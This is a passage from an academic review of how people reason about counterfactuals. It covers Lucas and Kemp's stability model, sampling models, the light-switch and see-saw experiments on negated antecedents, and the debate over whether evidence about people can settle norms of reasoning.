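Lucas and Kemp wanted a single model that could explain why people sometimes backtrack and sometimes don't. Pearl's method copies every background factor from the actual world into the imagined one. A reasoner could instead ignore what actually happened and draw every factor afresh from its usual probabilities. Lucas and Kemp combine these methods using a number s between 0 and 1, which they call stability. Let U be a background factor's actual value and U′ its value in the imagined world. Then:

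P(U′ | U) = s × δ(U) + (1 − s) × P(U′)

Here δ(U) gives a probability of 1 to the actual value and 0 to any other, and P(U′) on the right is the factor's ordinary probability. In other words, the reasoner copies the actual value with probability s, and otherwise draws a new one. A new draw may happen to give the same value again. If a factor is normally true with probability p, then the probability that it is true in the imagined world is:

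- s + (1 − s)p if it is actually true
- (1 − s)p if it is actually false

After setting the background factors, the reasoner treats the supposition as either an intervention or an observation. For an intervention, she deletes the equation for the supposed event, as Pearl does. For an observation, she keeps all the equations and considers only the imagined worlds in which the event happens.

In the bacon example, the background factors for the bacon (U_B) and for its smoke reaching the alarm (U_S) were both true that morning, and each is normally true with probability 0.9. Let s be 0.5.

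1. U_B is true in the imagined world with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The same goes for U_S.
2. If someone had switched the alarm off, its silence would be no evidence about the bacon. The probability that someone cooked bacon is therefore 0.95.
3. If the reasoner had simply observed that the alarm was silent, she has to consider why. The alarm sounds when U_B and U_S are both true, so the probability of silence is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975.
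4. The probability that someone cooked bacon but the smoke didn't reach the alarm is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.
5. So the probability of bacon, given that the alarm was silent, is 0.0475 / 0.0975, or about 0.487.

The result depends much more on how she interprets the supposition than on the value of s:

| Stability | Bacon, if the alarm was observed silent | Bacon, if the alarm was switched off |
|---|---|---|
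| s = 0 | 0.474 | 0.90 |
| s = 0.5 | 0.487 | 0.95 |
| s = 1 | No answer | 1 |

When s is 1, the model copies both the bacon and the air currents from the actual morning. An observation then has no answer, because the alarm can't be silent under those conditions, while an intervention gets Pearl's answer. When s is 0, the reasoner's knowledge of what happened that morning makes no difference.

Lucas and Kemp also suggest a way to interpret s, in which a world splits into two identical copies that then change independently. If the background factors change at random at a steady rate, s equals e^(−2l) at time l after the split, with a 2 because both copies have been changing. Stability is close to 1 just after the split and falls towards 0 as time passes. They admit that this interpretation doesn't suit every counterfactual. For example, "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" isn't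 about a particular time.

Different background factors could also have different values of s, which would let the model reflect findings about which facts people readily change. For example, the decision to stop at a bar could have a lower s than the flock of sheep that blocks the road. But someone would still have to choose those values, and the model doesn't explain why people imagine a different decision more readily than a road without sheep. Lucas and Kemp used the same s for everything in their experiments.

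### Hormones in mice

Lucas and Kemp's six experiments were all about hormones in laboratory mice. Participants answered yes or no and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these responses into probabilities. For example, a "yes" with complete confidence counted as 1, and a "yes" with no confidence as 0.5.

The same people took part in every experiment. Lucas and Kemp kept 64 of the 111 people who answered the counterfactual questions. They excluded the other 47 for getting at least one obvious question wrong, such as whether hormone A would be present if hormone A were present. A separate group of 79 people answered ordinary questions about some of the same systems, without being told what had actually happened, and 53 of them passed the checks.

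Experiment 1 tested whether people carry unrelated facts over to the imagined world. Hormones A and B were each rare and had no effect on each other, and one mouse had both. People were asked whether B would have been present if A had been absent. Pearl's method gives a probability of 1, and ignoring the facts about this mouse gives about 0.1. The average answer was 0.53 when the researchers described A's absence as something observed, and 0.72 when they attributed it to a special food that blocks A. With s set to 0.53, the value that best fits all six experiments, the model gives 0.58 in both cases, so it doesn't explain why the averages differ. Lucas and Kemp suggest that some people may have assumed that A and B shared a hidden cause.

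People who knew nothing about the actual mouse gave B an average probability of 0.41 or 0.46, depending on the question, even though they had read that only "a very small number" of mice had it. People seem to have avoided extreme answers in general, which may explain some of the apparent compromise between the actual world and the usual probabilities. Lucas and Kemp reply that answers in the later experiments were often far from one half, so participants can't simply have been guessing.

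Experiment 2 used a chain in which hormone A causes hormone B and B causes hormone C, as in the bacon example. The mouse had all three hormones. People were more likely to say that A would still have been present if special food had blocked B than if the researchers had observed B to be absent. The model predicts this pattern, which agrees with Sloman and Lagnado's finding about explicit prevention.

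Experiment 3 tested whether people believe that hidden factors determine chancy outcomes. In most mice, hormone C is present exactly when A is, but in a few mice the relation is reversed. One mouse has A but not C, so it must be one of the few. Someone who thinks that something hidden makes this mouse unusual should expect that it would have had C if it had lacked A. Someone who thinks the relation is just a matter of chance should expect that it would have lacked C too, because C usually matches A.

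In a second version, the researchers said that another hormone, B, reversed the relation. The average probability of C was 0.59 when the cause was hidden and 0.67 when it was named, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that people share Pearl's assumption that something determines each outcome, whether or not Dawid and Beckers are right to doubt it.

But people's answers in the second version were inconsistent. If A is absent, C is present exactly when B is, so the two hormones should get the same probability. Participants instead judged C more likely than B, and gave B a probability below one half. None of the models explains this, and Lucas and Kemp suggest that a few people may have found the relation hard to understand.

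### Do people make the smallest possible change?

Under both Pearl's and Hiddleston's theories, the reasoner should keep the imagined world as close as possible to the actual one, though the theories define closeness differently. Lucas and Kemp designed their next two experiments to test the assumption of closeness against Rips's version of Hiddleston's theory.

In Experiment 4, hormones A and B are both present in almost all mice, and either is enough to produce C. One unusual mouse has none of the three. Participants thought that if C had been present in this mouse, A and B would each more likely than not have been present too. Lucas and Kemp's model, with s at 0.53, gives each a probability of about 0.63, because it allows the mouse to have had both. The smallest change would add only one of them, as in the example of bacon and burnt toast, so each would get a probability of one half.

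In Experiment 5, A always causes C and B almost always does. A mouse has all three. If C had been absent, A would have had to be absent too. B could still have been present, since it occasionally fails to cause C, so a rule of making the smallest change would remove A and keep B. But B is rarely present without C, so Lucas and Kemp's model predicts that B would probably have been absent as well. Participants' answers supported the model. If they had followed the smallest-change rule and sometimes guessed, their average answer for B would have been as far below 1 as their average for A was above 0, but it was significantly further below 1.

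Grosu and colleagues tested the same assumption by having people choose between pictures of possible worlds. They analysed answers from 36 adults who had learned how coloured blocks switch on a light. In one case, the light needs both a green block and a purple block, and both are in place. To show what would have been the case if the light had been off, participants chose between a picture with the green block still in place and one with both blocks removed.

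When there was more than one possible cause and people had to reason backwards from the light, they chose the smaller change about as often as the larger one. When they reasoned forwards from a change to one of the blocks, they chose the closer world 96.3 per cent of the time. They also generally left a block alone if it had no effect on the light. So people seem to avoid pointless changes, but don't consistently prefer the smallest change when several could explain the supposed event.

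### How well does the model fit?

The results may be mixed because people switch between simpler methods. Perhaps some follow Pearl and others ignore the actual world, so that only their average looks like a compromise. Lucas and Kemp tested this in Experiment 6. In almost all mice, B matches A and C matches B, but one mouse has C and neither A nor B.

Participants thought that if the researchers had observed B to be present, A would have been more likely than C. Lucas and Kemp's model predicts this because it tends to keep both the match between A and B and the mismatch between B and C. Pearl's theory predicts that both A and C would have been absent, and the other models predict that C would have been more likely than A, so no mixture of Pearl's theory and the other models can make A more likely.

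Across all six experiments, the models did as follows:

| Model | Correlation with average answers | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Kemp's, with s = 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| A mixture of Pearl's and fresh draws | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Rips's version of Hiddleston's theory | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Fresh draws only (s = 0) | 0.66 | 2.08 |
| Pearl's | 0.21 | 4.28 |

Lucas and Kemp's model also fitted more than half of the participants better than any rival did. When they fitted the parameter s to part of the data and predicted the rest, total error rose only from 0.28 to 0.29.

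Pearl's theory does worst partly because it predicts only extreme answers, while people give moderate ones. But when Lucas and Kemp added random guessing to it, its error was still 1.85. It also does badly because several of the experiments asked about the causes of an event without mentioning an intervention, which is when people are most likely to backtrack. It would have done much better on a set of questions about the effects of an intervention.

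When Lucas and Kemp reanalysed Rips's four experiments, their model faced a closer competing model. They took "usually" to mean a probability of 0.8 and assumed 0.5 wherever Rips hadn't specified how common something was. Their model's predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for Rips's own model. The accuracy is practically the same, though their model has the advantage of using one adjustable number where his uses two. The best value of s was 0.68 rather than the earlier 0.53, so stability doesn't seem to be a constant of human reasoning.

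### What the averages hide

Lucas and Kemp's formula describes a compromise between the actual world and what is normal, but it doesn't tell us what people do in their heads to reach one. In 2026, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, proposed a process that could produce it, which they call the Exogenous Sampler, or EXS. It works like this:

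1. The reasoner uses what actually happened to infer the values of the background factors.
2. Starting there, she takes a random walk through other combinations of values. The steps favour combinations that are normally more common.
3. She stops after a limited number of steps, and answers using the probabilities that the background factors have by then.

A short walk keeps the reasoner close to the actual world, but her starting point matters less as the walk gets longer, until only the usual probabilities count. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as a high value of s. In one of the paper's examples, bacon is normally cooked half the time, and someone cooked it today. Lucas and Kemp's model with s at 0.5 gives a probability of 0.75 that its background factor is true in the imagined world, while a twelve-step walk gives 0.60.

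Rehder and colleagues compared this model with three others. The first was Lucas and Kemp's. The second, the Counterfactual Mutation Sampler (MS/CF), also takes a random walk from the actual world, but through combinations of the observed events instead of the background factors. The third was a baseline model that did not use the actual world.

The participants were 47 students at New York University. They learned that in mice, hormone A usually causes B, and that B and C each usually cause D. They had to answer eleven questions about these relations correctly before continuing. Each student then made 56 judgments: 23 about ordinary probabilities, 22 about what would have happened in particular mice, and 11 about whether one hormone was present or absent because of another. These were enough judgments to fit every model to each student separately.

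| Model | Share of students it fitted best | Average correlation with a student's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Kemp's | 39.6% | 0.676 |
| EXS | 29.2% | 0.675 |
| Baseline | 20.8% | 0.566 |
| MS/CF | 10.4% | 0.612 |

(These percentages correspond to 19, 14, 10 and 5 students, which adds up to 48 rather than 47.)

EXS fits almost exactly as well as Lucas and Kemp's model, and students with a high s in that model generally had a short walk in EXS. The judgments therefore give little reason to prefer either. But because EXS describes a process that takes time, it could be used to predict how quickly people answer, or what happens under time pressure. Someone in a hurry would presumably take fewer steps and stay closer to what actually happened. Rehder and colleagues didn't test such predictions in this experiment.

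A model can predict a group's average answers very well while missing much of how each person answers, because averaging cancels out a lot of individual variation. For counterfactual questions, both models' predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the students' average answers, but the average correlation with individual students' answers was 0.64. For judgments about which hormone was responsible, the correlations were about 0.95 and 0.73.

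The students also differed widely in how much they relied on the actual world. A few had values of s above 0.75 and a few were close to 0, while most were in between. The median was 0.264, about half the 0.53 that Lucas and Kemp had found. The experiments used different questions and fitted the models differently, so the lower median doesn't show that these students paid less attention to the facts. But the difference is another reason not to treat 0.53 as the normal human value.

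Some of the models' errors were systematic. For example, the students judged whether a mouse that had A, C and D but not B would still have had D if C had been absent. Both models gave D a higher probability than the students did, because the models assigned a substantial probability to B being present and causing D. The students seem to have assumed that B would still have been absent, perhaps because B had little to do with the supposition about C. If so, they copied some facts from the actual world and drew others afresh, which a model with a single value of s can't capture.

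### Observing, intervening and imagining

People can think about an intervention they are planning or one they only imagine having made. If they reasoned about both in the same way, they would be ignoring what they know actually happened.

Lucas and Kemp discuss a 2009 study by Meder, Hagmayer and Waldmann that raised this possibility. The study found no significant difference between people's judgments about counterfactual interventions and their judgments about interventions where they didn't know what had actually happened. But participants had to learn how four variables were related from 50 to 60 examples, which may have been so difficult that it hid any difference.

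In Lucas and Kemp's simpler experiments, people's answers about what would happen if a hormone were blocked depended on what they knew about the actual mouse. When special food blocked hormone A, people gave an average probability of 0.72 that the unrelated hormone B would be present if they knew the mouse had actually had it, and 0.46 if they knew nothing about the mouse. In the chain of three hormones, people who imagined blocking B were also more likely to say that A would be present if they knew it actually had been. When the researchers described B's absence as an observation, this knowledge made no significant difference to people's answers about A.

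Rehder and colleagues cite *Conditionals and the Hierarchy of Causal Queries* (Skovgaard-Olsen, Stephan and Waldmann, 2021), which deals with the different kinds of causal question, for comparison with their own design. They asked the same students both ordinary and counterfactual questions, so they could check whether each student answered the two kinds differently. Most did. For instance, when a mouse had all four hormones, students usually gave a hormone a higher probability in the counterfactual question than in the matching question about an unknown mouse. But the baseline model best fitted about a fifth of the students, who gave nearly the same answers whether or not they knew what had actually happened.

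## What do judgements about the wording of counterfactuals show?

In the experiments on machines and hormones, people may have disagreed because they were unsure how the system worked. In *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018) used a system simple enough for people to understand completely. A long hallway has one light and a switch at each end. The light is on when the switches are both up or both down, and off otherwise. Right now both switches are up, so the light is on.

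Participants saw a wiring diagram, and each of them judged one of five sentences true, false or indeterminate. Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg, in *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, report the results like this:

| Sentence | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| If switch A was down, the light would be off. | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
| If switch B was down, the light would be off. | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
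| If switch A or switch B was down, the light would be off. | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| If switch A and switch B were not both up, the light would be off. | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| If switch A and switch B were not both up, the light would be on. | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

These figures exclude 38 per cent of the 2,299 responses. Most of the excluded participants had failed a check that required them to judge it false that the light would be off if both switches were down. The remaining participants therefore knew that the light stays on if both switches move.

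"A or B is down" and "A and B are not both up" describe the same arrangements of the switches. In a separate test with both switches down, 81 per cent of people called the "or" sentence true and 91 per cent the "not both" sentence. So people mostly agree about when these sentences are true, but they respond very differently when the same words follow "if".

"Not both up" doesn't seem to be merely harder to read, since another group rated the two counterfactuals about equally natural. Also, when Ciardelli and colleagues changed the circuit so that the light was on only if both switches were up, 95 per cent accepted the "or" counterfactual and 85 per cent accepted the "not both" one.

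### The principle at stake

Because the closest-worlds theory looks only at the most similar worlds where the antecedent is true, it implies a principle that Romoli and colleagues call Negated Conjunction: from "if not A, C" and "if not B, C", infer "if not both A and B, C". Here is the proof for the switches:

1. Suppose the light is off in all the closest worlds where A is down, and in all the closest worlds where B is down.
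2. Take any of the closest worlds where the switches are not both up. At least one switch is down there. Say it is A.
3. No world where A is down is closer than this one, because any such world is also a world where the switches are not both up.
4. So this is one of the closest worlds where A is down, and the light is off in it. The same reasoning applies if B is the switch that is down.
5. Therefore, if the switches were not both up, the light would be off.

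The proof doesn't depend on what makes worlds similar. Lewis could answer the objection about Nixon's button by choosing a different kind of similarity, but no kind of similarity makes the two premises here true and the conclusion false.

Yet about two thirds of people accepted each premise, and only 22 per cent accepted the conclusion. Each person judged only one sentence, so the study could not observe anyone accepting both premises and rejecting the conclusion. But if the groups were alike, at least 31 per cent (66 + 65 − 100) would have accepted both premises, so at least 9 per cent would have accepted both without accepting the conclusion. The real share is probably much higher, because the switches play the same role and few people would accept one premise but not the other.

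### What "or" adds

The high figure for "A or B was down" fits an older observation. In 1975, Kit Fine pointed out that "if John had taken Syntax or Semantics, he would solve this exercise" seems to imply both that he would solve it if he had taken Syntax and that he would solve it if he had taken Semantics. This inference is called simplification. The closest-worlds theory doesn't guarantee it, because the worlds where John takes Syntax may be closer than the ones where he takes Semantics, and then the Semantics worlds don't affect whether the sentence is true.

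Adding simplification to the theory without changing anything else would let a reasoner draw false conclusions. "Someone struck the match" is logically equivalent to "someone struck the match, or someone soaked it and struck it". If a reasoner may swap equivalent antecedents, she can go from "if someone had struck the match, it would have lit" to "if someone had struck it, or soaked it and struck it, it would have lit". By simplification, she can then conclude that the match would have lit if someone had soaked it and struck it. So she has to give up either simplification or the swapping of equivalents, unless she accepts that adding a condition to an antecedent never makes a true counterfactual false.

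Simplification also has apparent exceptions. Lassiter's *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* discusses the sentence "if it were raining or snowing in Washington, D.C., it would be raining". Someone can reasonably believe this because snow is rare there, but shouldn't conclude that if it were snowing, it would be raining.

Ciardelli and colleagues nevertheless think simplification explains most people's answers about the light. They use inquisitive semantics, a theory on which the meaning of a sentence includes the alternatives it raises as well as the conditions under which it is true. "A or B was down" raises two alternatives, which the reasoner considers one at a time. The light would be off in each case, so she accepts the counterfactual. "Not both up" raises only one alternative, which covers every arrangement except the actual one.

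This explains how the two sentences can differ, but not why people reject the "not both" sentence. The closest-worlds theory still makes that sentence true if both single-switch sentences are. Ciardelli and colleagues therefore replace closeness with a rule about which facts a supposition calls into question. A reasoner gives up any fact that helps make the supposition false, along with anything that causally depends on such a fact. She keeps everything else, and accepts the counterfactual if the causal laws then guarantee its consequent.

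- If she supposes that A was down, she gives up A's position and the state of the light. She has no reason to give up B's position, so B is still up and the light is off.
- If she supposes that the switches were not both up, both positions are in question. Either switch could be down, or both could. The light is off in two of these arrangements and on in the third, so she can't conclude that it would be off.

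The order of the questions provides some support for this account. Half of the participants judged the sentence about both switches being down before their main sentence. Only 53 per cent of those who judged "if switch A was down, the light would be off" second accepted it, compared with 80 per cent of those who judged it first. Apparently, once people had imagined moving both switches, some stopped assuming that B would stay up. The order made little difference to the "not both" sentence, which 25 per cent accepted when they judged it second and 20 per cent when they judged it first.

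### Is the word "not" responsible?

Romoli and colleagues noticed that the premises in the original experiment used "down", while the conclusion used "not". To test whether this mattered, they ran four experiments about twins called Arthur and Bill, who are both on the left of a see-saw and want to balance it. The see-saw balances only if they sit on opposite sides. This scenario seems to have been easier to follow than the circuit, since 98 per cent of those asked knew that the see-saw would not balance if both twins were on the right.

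In the first experiment, people were less likely to accept that the see-saw would be balanced "if Arthur and Bill were not both on the left" than "if Arthur or Bill were on the right", which replicated the original result. But people were also reluctant to accept that it would be balanced "if Arthur or Bill were not on the left", and their answers did not differ significantly from those for the "not both" sentence. Ciardelli and colleagues' theory predicts that people would instead judge the "or Bill were not on the left" sentence like the "on the right" sentence.

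Perhaps some participants took "Arthur or Bill were not on the left" to mean that neither was. To rule this out, Romoli and colleagues tested "if Arthur was not on the left or Bill was not on the left". People still accepted it less often than the matching sentence with "on the right". In another experiment, they removed the "if" and had people match plain sentences to pictures. "Not" also lowered agreement with these sentences, but by less than in counterfactuals.

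The most telling comparison is between two sentences without "and" or "or". People accepted "if Arthur was on the right, the see-saw would be balanced" much more often than "if Arthur was not on the left, the see-saw would be balanced", although Arthur can sit only on the left or the right. The participants also chose pictures of what things would look like if the antecedent were true. Only 11 per cent included the picture with both twins on the right when the antecedent said that one twin was on the right, compared with about half when it said that one twin was not on the left, and about three quarters when it said that the twins were not both on the left.

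Romoli and colleagues explain this by appeal to the question people think is under discussion. If the question is where both twins are sitting, "Arthur was not on the left" raises two alternatives: Arthur is on the right with Bill on the left, or both are on the right. The counterfactual is true only if the see-saw balances in the closest worlds for *each* alternative, and it doesn't balance with both twins on the right. Someone who reads "not" this way will reject the conclusion of Negated Conjunction, but she will also reject the premises when they contain "not". On this explanation, the original result doesn't refute the principle, and the closest-worlds theory can be kept with a richer account of negation.

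An earlier result conflicts with this explanation. Ciardelli and colleagues ran a follow-up with "not up" in place of "down", and 75 per cent of people still accepted the sentence about switch A, 65 per cent the one about switch B, and 60 per cent the one with "or". Romoli and colleagues reply that this follow-up is hard to trust because it excluded 72 per cent of responses. They also suggest that "not" may have applied only to the word "up", but admit they can't fully explain the difference. Their theory also leaves part of their own picture results unexplained. Under the theory, "not on the left" and "not both on the left" each raise the alternative with both twins on the right, yet people chose that picture more often after "not both".

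Schulz (2019), in *The similarity approach strikes back*, also blames negation rather than similarity. In her version of the hallway, switch A is up, B is down and the power is off. Participants judged the claim that the light would still be off if the power was on and the switches were "not both up". According to Romoli and colleagues, 59 per cent of her participants called it false and 26 per cent called it true.

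This is a problem for Ciardelli and colleagues as well as for the ordinary closest-worlds theory. The switches are already not both up, so the supposition gives no reason to move them. If the electricity were restored and the switches left alone, the light would stay off, so the sentence is true on both theories. Schulz explains the judgements by proposing that "not both up" raises three separate alternatives, including the one where both switches are down. In *Negation and Alternatives in Conditional Antecedents*, McHugh and Cremers (2019) found more support for a variant of her theory than for the others they tested. But in Schulz's own version, the alternatives depend only on the words that "not" applies to. "Arthur was not on the left" doesn't mention Bill, so her version can't explain why people treat it differently from "Arthur was on the right".

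### Riflemen and rock fans

Lassiter accepts the result about the light but argues that the causal solution is too strict, because it requires the consequent to hold in every arrangement that the causal laws allow, however unlikely. Suppose ten riflemen shoot a prisoner on a colonel's order. It seems true that if the colonel had given the order and the ten had not all fired, the prisoner would still have died. On Ciardelli and colleagues' account this isn't true, because all ten might have held their fire. Or suppose 90,000 people attend a Rolling Stones concert. If not all of them had come, there would surely still have been a large crowd, but on the same account this isn't true either, because the stadium might have been empty.

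Lassiter's examples appeal to his readers' judgement, and he reports no experiment. Still, they show that "not all" and "not both" don't always lead people to treat every possibility equally. He proposes that a reasoner should weight each way of making the antecedent true by its probability, after she has given up the facts in question. If X is one of these ways, its weight is:

W(X) = P(X) / (the sum of the probabilities of all the ways)

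For the light, he assumes that each switch is equally likely to be up or down. For a case with two riflemen, he assumes that the colonel gives the order with probability 0.99 and that each rifleman then fails to fire with probability 0.1.

| | Light: "not both up" | Riflemen: "not both fired" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first is different | 0.25 | 0.089 |
| Only the second is different | 0.25 | 0.089 |
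| Both are different | 0.25 | 0.020 |
| Probability of the consequent | 0.50 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67 (light off) | 0.178 / 0.198 ≈ 0.90 (prisoner dies) |

Lassiter suggests that the middling value of two thirds may explain why so many people answered "indeterminate" about the light. The method also explains the sentence about rain and snow. If rain has a probability of 0.02 and snow 0.001, the probability of rain given that it rains or snows is about 0.95.

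### Which inference is correct?

Everyone in this debate agrees that the light is off if one switch is down and on if both are. They disagree about which of these arrangements people are meant to consider when evaluating a particular sentence, so there are two ways to interpret the experiments.

One possibility is that people have noticed that Negated Conjunction is a bad inference. Someone who learns only that the switches would not both have been up doesn't know how they would have been set, so she seems right to take seriously the case where both are down. The participants who did so were not obviously confused, since they had passed a check on that case. In the see-saw experiments, about 80 per cent of those who answered "indeterminate" said that there was no right answer, rather than that they didn't know it. If people are right to reject the inference, a reasoner who relies on it will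 be too confident that the light would be off.

There is similar evidence against other rules of the closest-worlds theory. McHugh and Klochowicz (2024), in *New Experimental Evidence Against the Similarity Approach to Conditionals*, tested Reciprocity, the rule that "if B, C" follows from "if A, B", "if B, A" and "if A, C". Half of their participants judged that the rule fails in at least one scenario.

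The other interpretation is that the wording changes the supposition, so the experiments show what English sentences convey and don't count against the inference. Schwarz, in *Champollion, Ciardelli, and Zhang on de Morgan's law*, suspects something like this. "A or B was down" draws attention to each switch separately, which may make a world with both down seem remote, whereas "not both up" draws attention to their joint position, so that world seems as close as the others. He points out that it sounds very odd to assert the "or" counterfactual and deny the "not both" one in the same sentence. If one were simply true and the other false, a speaker should be able to say so without sounding odd.

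Schwarz also thinks that the 21.5 per cent who said the light would be on probably misread "not both up" as "both not up". Excluding such misreadings would raise the share who accept that the light would be off from 22 to about 28 per cent, still far below 69.

Ciardelli and colleagues had already objected to explanations of this kind. They argued that every participant read the same description of the hallway, and that no experiment could test the theory if an antecedent can freely change which worlds count as close. It is fair to ask for a more precise account of how wording affects closeness. But their own results on question order show that people's assumptions about the other switch change easily, even when the antecedent stays the same.

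A calculation makes it clearer what the disagreement is about. Let a be the probability that only switch A is down, b the probability that only B is down, and c the probability that both are. Suppose the reasoner treats each antecedent as something she has learned, without assuming that the other switch stays up:

- The probability that the light is off, given that A is down, is a / (a + c).
- The probability that the light is off, given that the switches are not both up, is (a + b) / (a + b + c).

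The probability given "not both up" is never lower than the probability given that A is down. If a, b and c are equal, the first is two thirds and the second is one half. So someone who is sure about "if A was down" but doubtful about "if they were not both up" must be keeping B fixed when judging the first sentence and letting it vary when judging the second.

There can be a good reason to do this. Supposing that A was down gives no reason to move B, whereas supposing that the switches were not both up doesn't single out a switch to leave in place. But the reasoner is then assuming that only one switch would have moved when she judges the premises, and not when she judges the conclusion. If she keeps that assumption throughout, the light would have been off in every case. If she allows both switches to move throughout, she should doubt the premises as well.

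An ideal reasoner can't learn from the percentages which assumption to make, but she can learn that people may hear a different supposition from the one she intends. If a caretaker wants to know what would have happened if somebody had brushed against one of the switches, the reasoner should hold the other switch in place and answer that the light would have been off. If two people had set the switches independently, each by tossing a coin, and the switches had not both been up, she should give the light a two-thirds probability of being off.

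## When can evidence about people change our view of the norm?

When people reject an inference that a theory of counterfactuals allows, either the people or the theory could be wrong. Counting how many people reject it doesn't show which. In *Norm Conflicts and Conditionals*, Skovgaard-Olsen, Kellen and colleagues (2019) illustrate the general problem with the example of tax. Many people pay in cash to avoid it, but that doesn't make avoiding it legitimate. Philosophers since David Hume have warned against inferring what ought to be from what is.

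Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting “ought” from “is”*, accuse psychologists of drawing such inferences when they study reasoning. They distinguish three meanings of "ought" and its relatives:

- Evaluative: "Poverty should not exist."
- Directive: "You must take the second exit from the roundabout", which is good advice only for someone who wants to go that way.
- Epistemic: "Ron should be able to catch the 4:25 to Birmingham", which expresses an expectation.

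They have no objection to directive claims in psychology, because experiments can help show which method serves a given goal. They object when psychologists claim that people ought to follow logic or probability theory whatever their goals, and then use people's answers to decide which of these theories is the right one.

Their main example is a puzzle called the selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, C, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the statement "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." In standard logic the answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would make the statement false. People often choose the 4 and ignore the 7.

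Keith Stanovich and Richard West once argued that logic was the right standard for this task because the most able participants followed it, though these were only 10 to 20 per cent of those tested. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater preferred a standard based on information, which fits what most people do. If the cards come from a large pack where vowels and even numbers are both rare, finding a vowel behind the 4 would be useful evidence for the rule. Elqayam and Evans think both pairs of researchers inferred a norm from behaviour, and reached different norms because they looked at different people. Elqayam and Evans call the difficulty of choosing between rival norms the arbitration problem. They think evidence can help us choose between descriptions of people, but not between norms. Stanovich and West later stopped arguing from behaviour to norms.

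Using a majority vote to judge counterfactuals raises the same problem. The vote would have favoured Pearl's theory in Sloman and Lagnado's experiments and backtracking in some of those by Gerstenberg and colleagues, but an ideal reasoner's standard shouldn't depend on which volunteers took part.

Elqayam and Evans also think that preoccupation with norms distorts research. Psychologists often score conditional reasoning by adding the valid inferences people accept to the invalid ones they reject, although accepting an inference and rejecting one may involve different thinking. Research on counterfactuals runs a similar risk when it sorts answers by whether they fit Pearl's or Hiddleston's account, since about half the people in one large experiment fitted neither.

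### Is the right theory usually what's in dispute?

Crupi and Girotto (2014), in *From is to ought, and back*, agree that experiments can't choose between norms, but they deny that psychologists usually need to. To show that an answer is irrational, a critic has to establish four things, and the charge fails if any of them is wrong. Suppose a critic accuses someone of irrationality for saying that if the smoke alarm had been silent, nobody would have cooked bacon:

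| What the critic must establish | What Crupi and Girotto call a failure | How the charge could fail here |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is a binding standard | Arbitration | Pearl's theory may not be the right standard |
| The critic has correctly translated the problem into the theory's terms | Data mismatch | The person may have imagined finding the alarm silent, not switching it off |
| The critic has correctly translated the answer | Response mismatch | The person may only mean that this is the likeliest reason for the silence |
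| The translated answer conflicts with the theory | Norm misapplication | The critic may have worked out the theory's answer wrongly |

Only the top row requires a choice between norms. Crupi and Girotto treat the selection task as a dispute about data mismatch. Oaksford and Chater could say, without rejecting logic, that people took the four cards to be a sample from a larger pack and took "if" to express a conditional probability.

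A charge of irrationality sometimes survives this kind of scrutiny. Most physicians judge that a patient with a blocked artery in the lung is more likely to have breathlessness *and* weakness on one side of the body than to have the weakness. This can't be right, since every patient with both symptoms has the weakness. Critics have suggested many readings of "and" and "probable" that would make the judgment reasonable, and researchers have designed better experiments to rule them out. According to Crupi and Girotto, people still make the error in those experiments.

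In other cases, evidence about people can lead theorists to discover that they have misunderstood what their own norm requires. Participants in one task had to choose between two equally likely diagnoses. They knew how often patients with one disease had a certain symptom, and could ask for one more number. People tended to ask how common a second symptom was in the same disease. Researchers called this irrational because participants hadn't asked how common the first symptom was in the other disease. In 2009, Crupi and two colleagues calculated that the popular choice was the best one by the researchers' own standard, probability theory. Others dispute that calculation, but nobody in the debate still defends the original charge of irrationality.

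### Norms as tools for interpreting people

The psychologist Ulrike Hahn, replying to Elqayam and Evans, argues that researchers can't describe reasoning well without norms. When someone says something puzzling, we look for an interpretation that makes it sensible, and psychologists do the same with participants' puzzling answers. In studies of perception, for example, researchers work out how well an ideal observer could do with the available information, compare this with human performance, and then add human limits to the ideal observer until the two match.

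Hahn denies that this involves inferring "ought" from "is". She takes Oaksford and Chater to be claiming that probability theory makes sense of what participants did. Whether people *should* follow probability theory is a separate question that depends on other arguments, such as the argument that someone who breaks its laws will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. A mismatch between people and theory can prompt researchers to reconsider what counts as sensible, but they need reasons beyond the data.

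In *Neurath's ship*, Waldmann (2011) makes the stronger claim that nobody can model causal judgments without some normative theory of what a causal judgment is. But he warns against attributing a whole theory to people just because it predicts some of their answers. The theory may include untested assumptions, and a simpler account may predict those answers equally well. He recommends starting with a normative theory and then replacing the parts that don't fit people, like sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. The resulting theory may be a caricature of any norm that a philosopher would accept.

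Waldmann's revision improves a description of how people reason, but we can't assume that it also improves the norm. Lucas and Kemp, for example, added a stability parameter to Pearl's theory so that it would fit human judgments better. That gives us good reason to think that people don't reason exactly as Pearl's theory says, but it isn't yet a reason to abandon the theory as the norm.

The philosopher Jonathan Weinberg presents Elqayam and Evans with a dilemma. Because they are unwilling to establish norms by pure reflection, they must accept either that some facts about the world count as evidence about how people ought to reason, or that we have no way to find out how people ought to reason. The dilemma doesn't show which facts count, but facts about which ways of reasoning work are more promising candidates than facts about which are popular.

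### Holding people to their own standards

Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues separate the question of which norm a person follows from the question of what makes it a norm. They think experiments can answer the first question, and they tested this on indicative conditionals. According to one theory, the probability of "if A, C" is the probability of C given A. According to a rival theory, A should also be a reason for C. The theories differ on sentences whose two halves are unrelated, such as the claim that Stephen will dress well for a date if his neighbour likes milk on his cornflakes.

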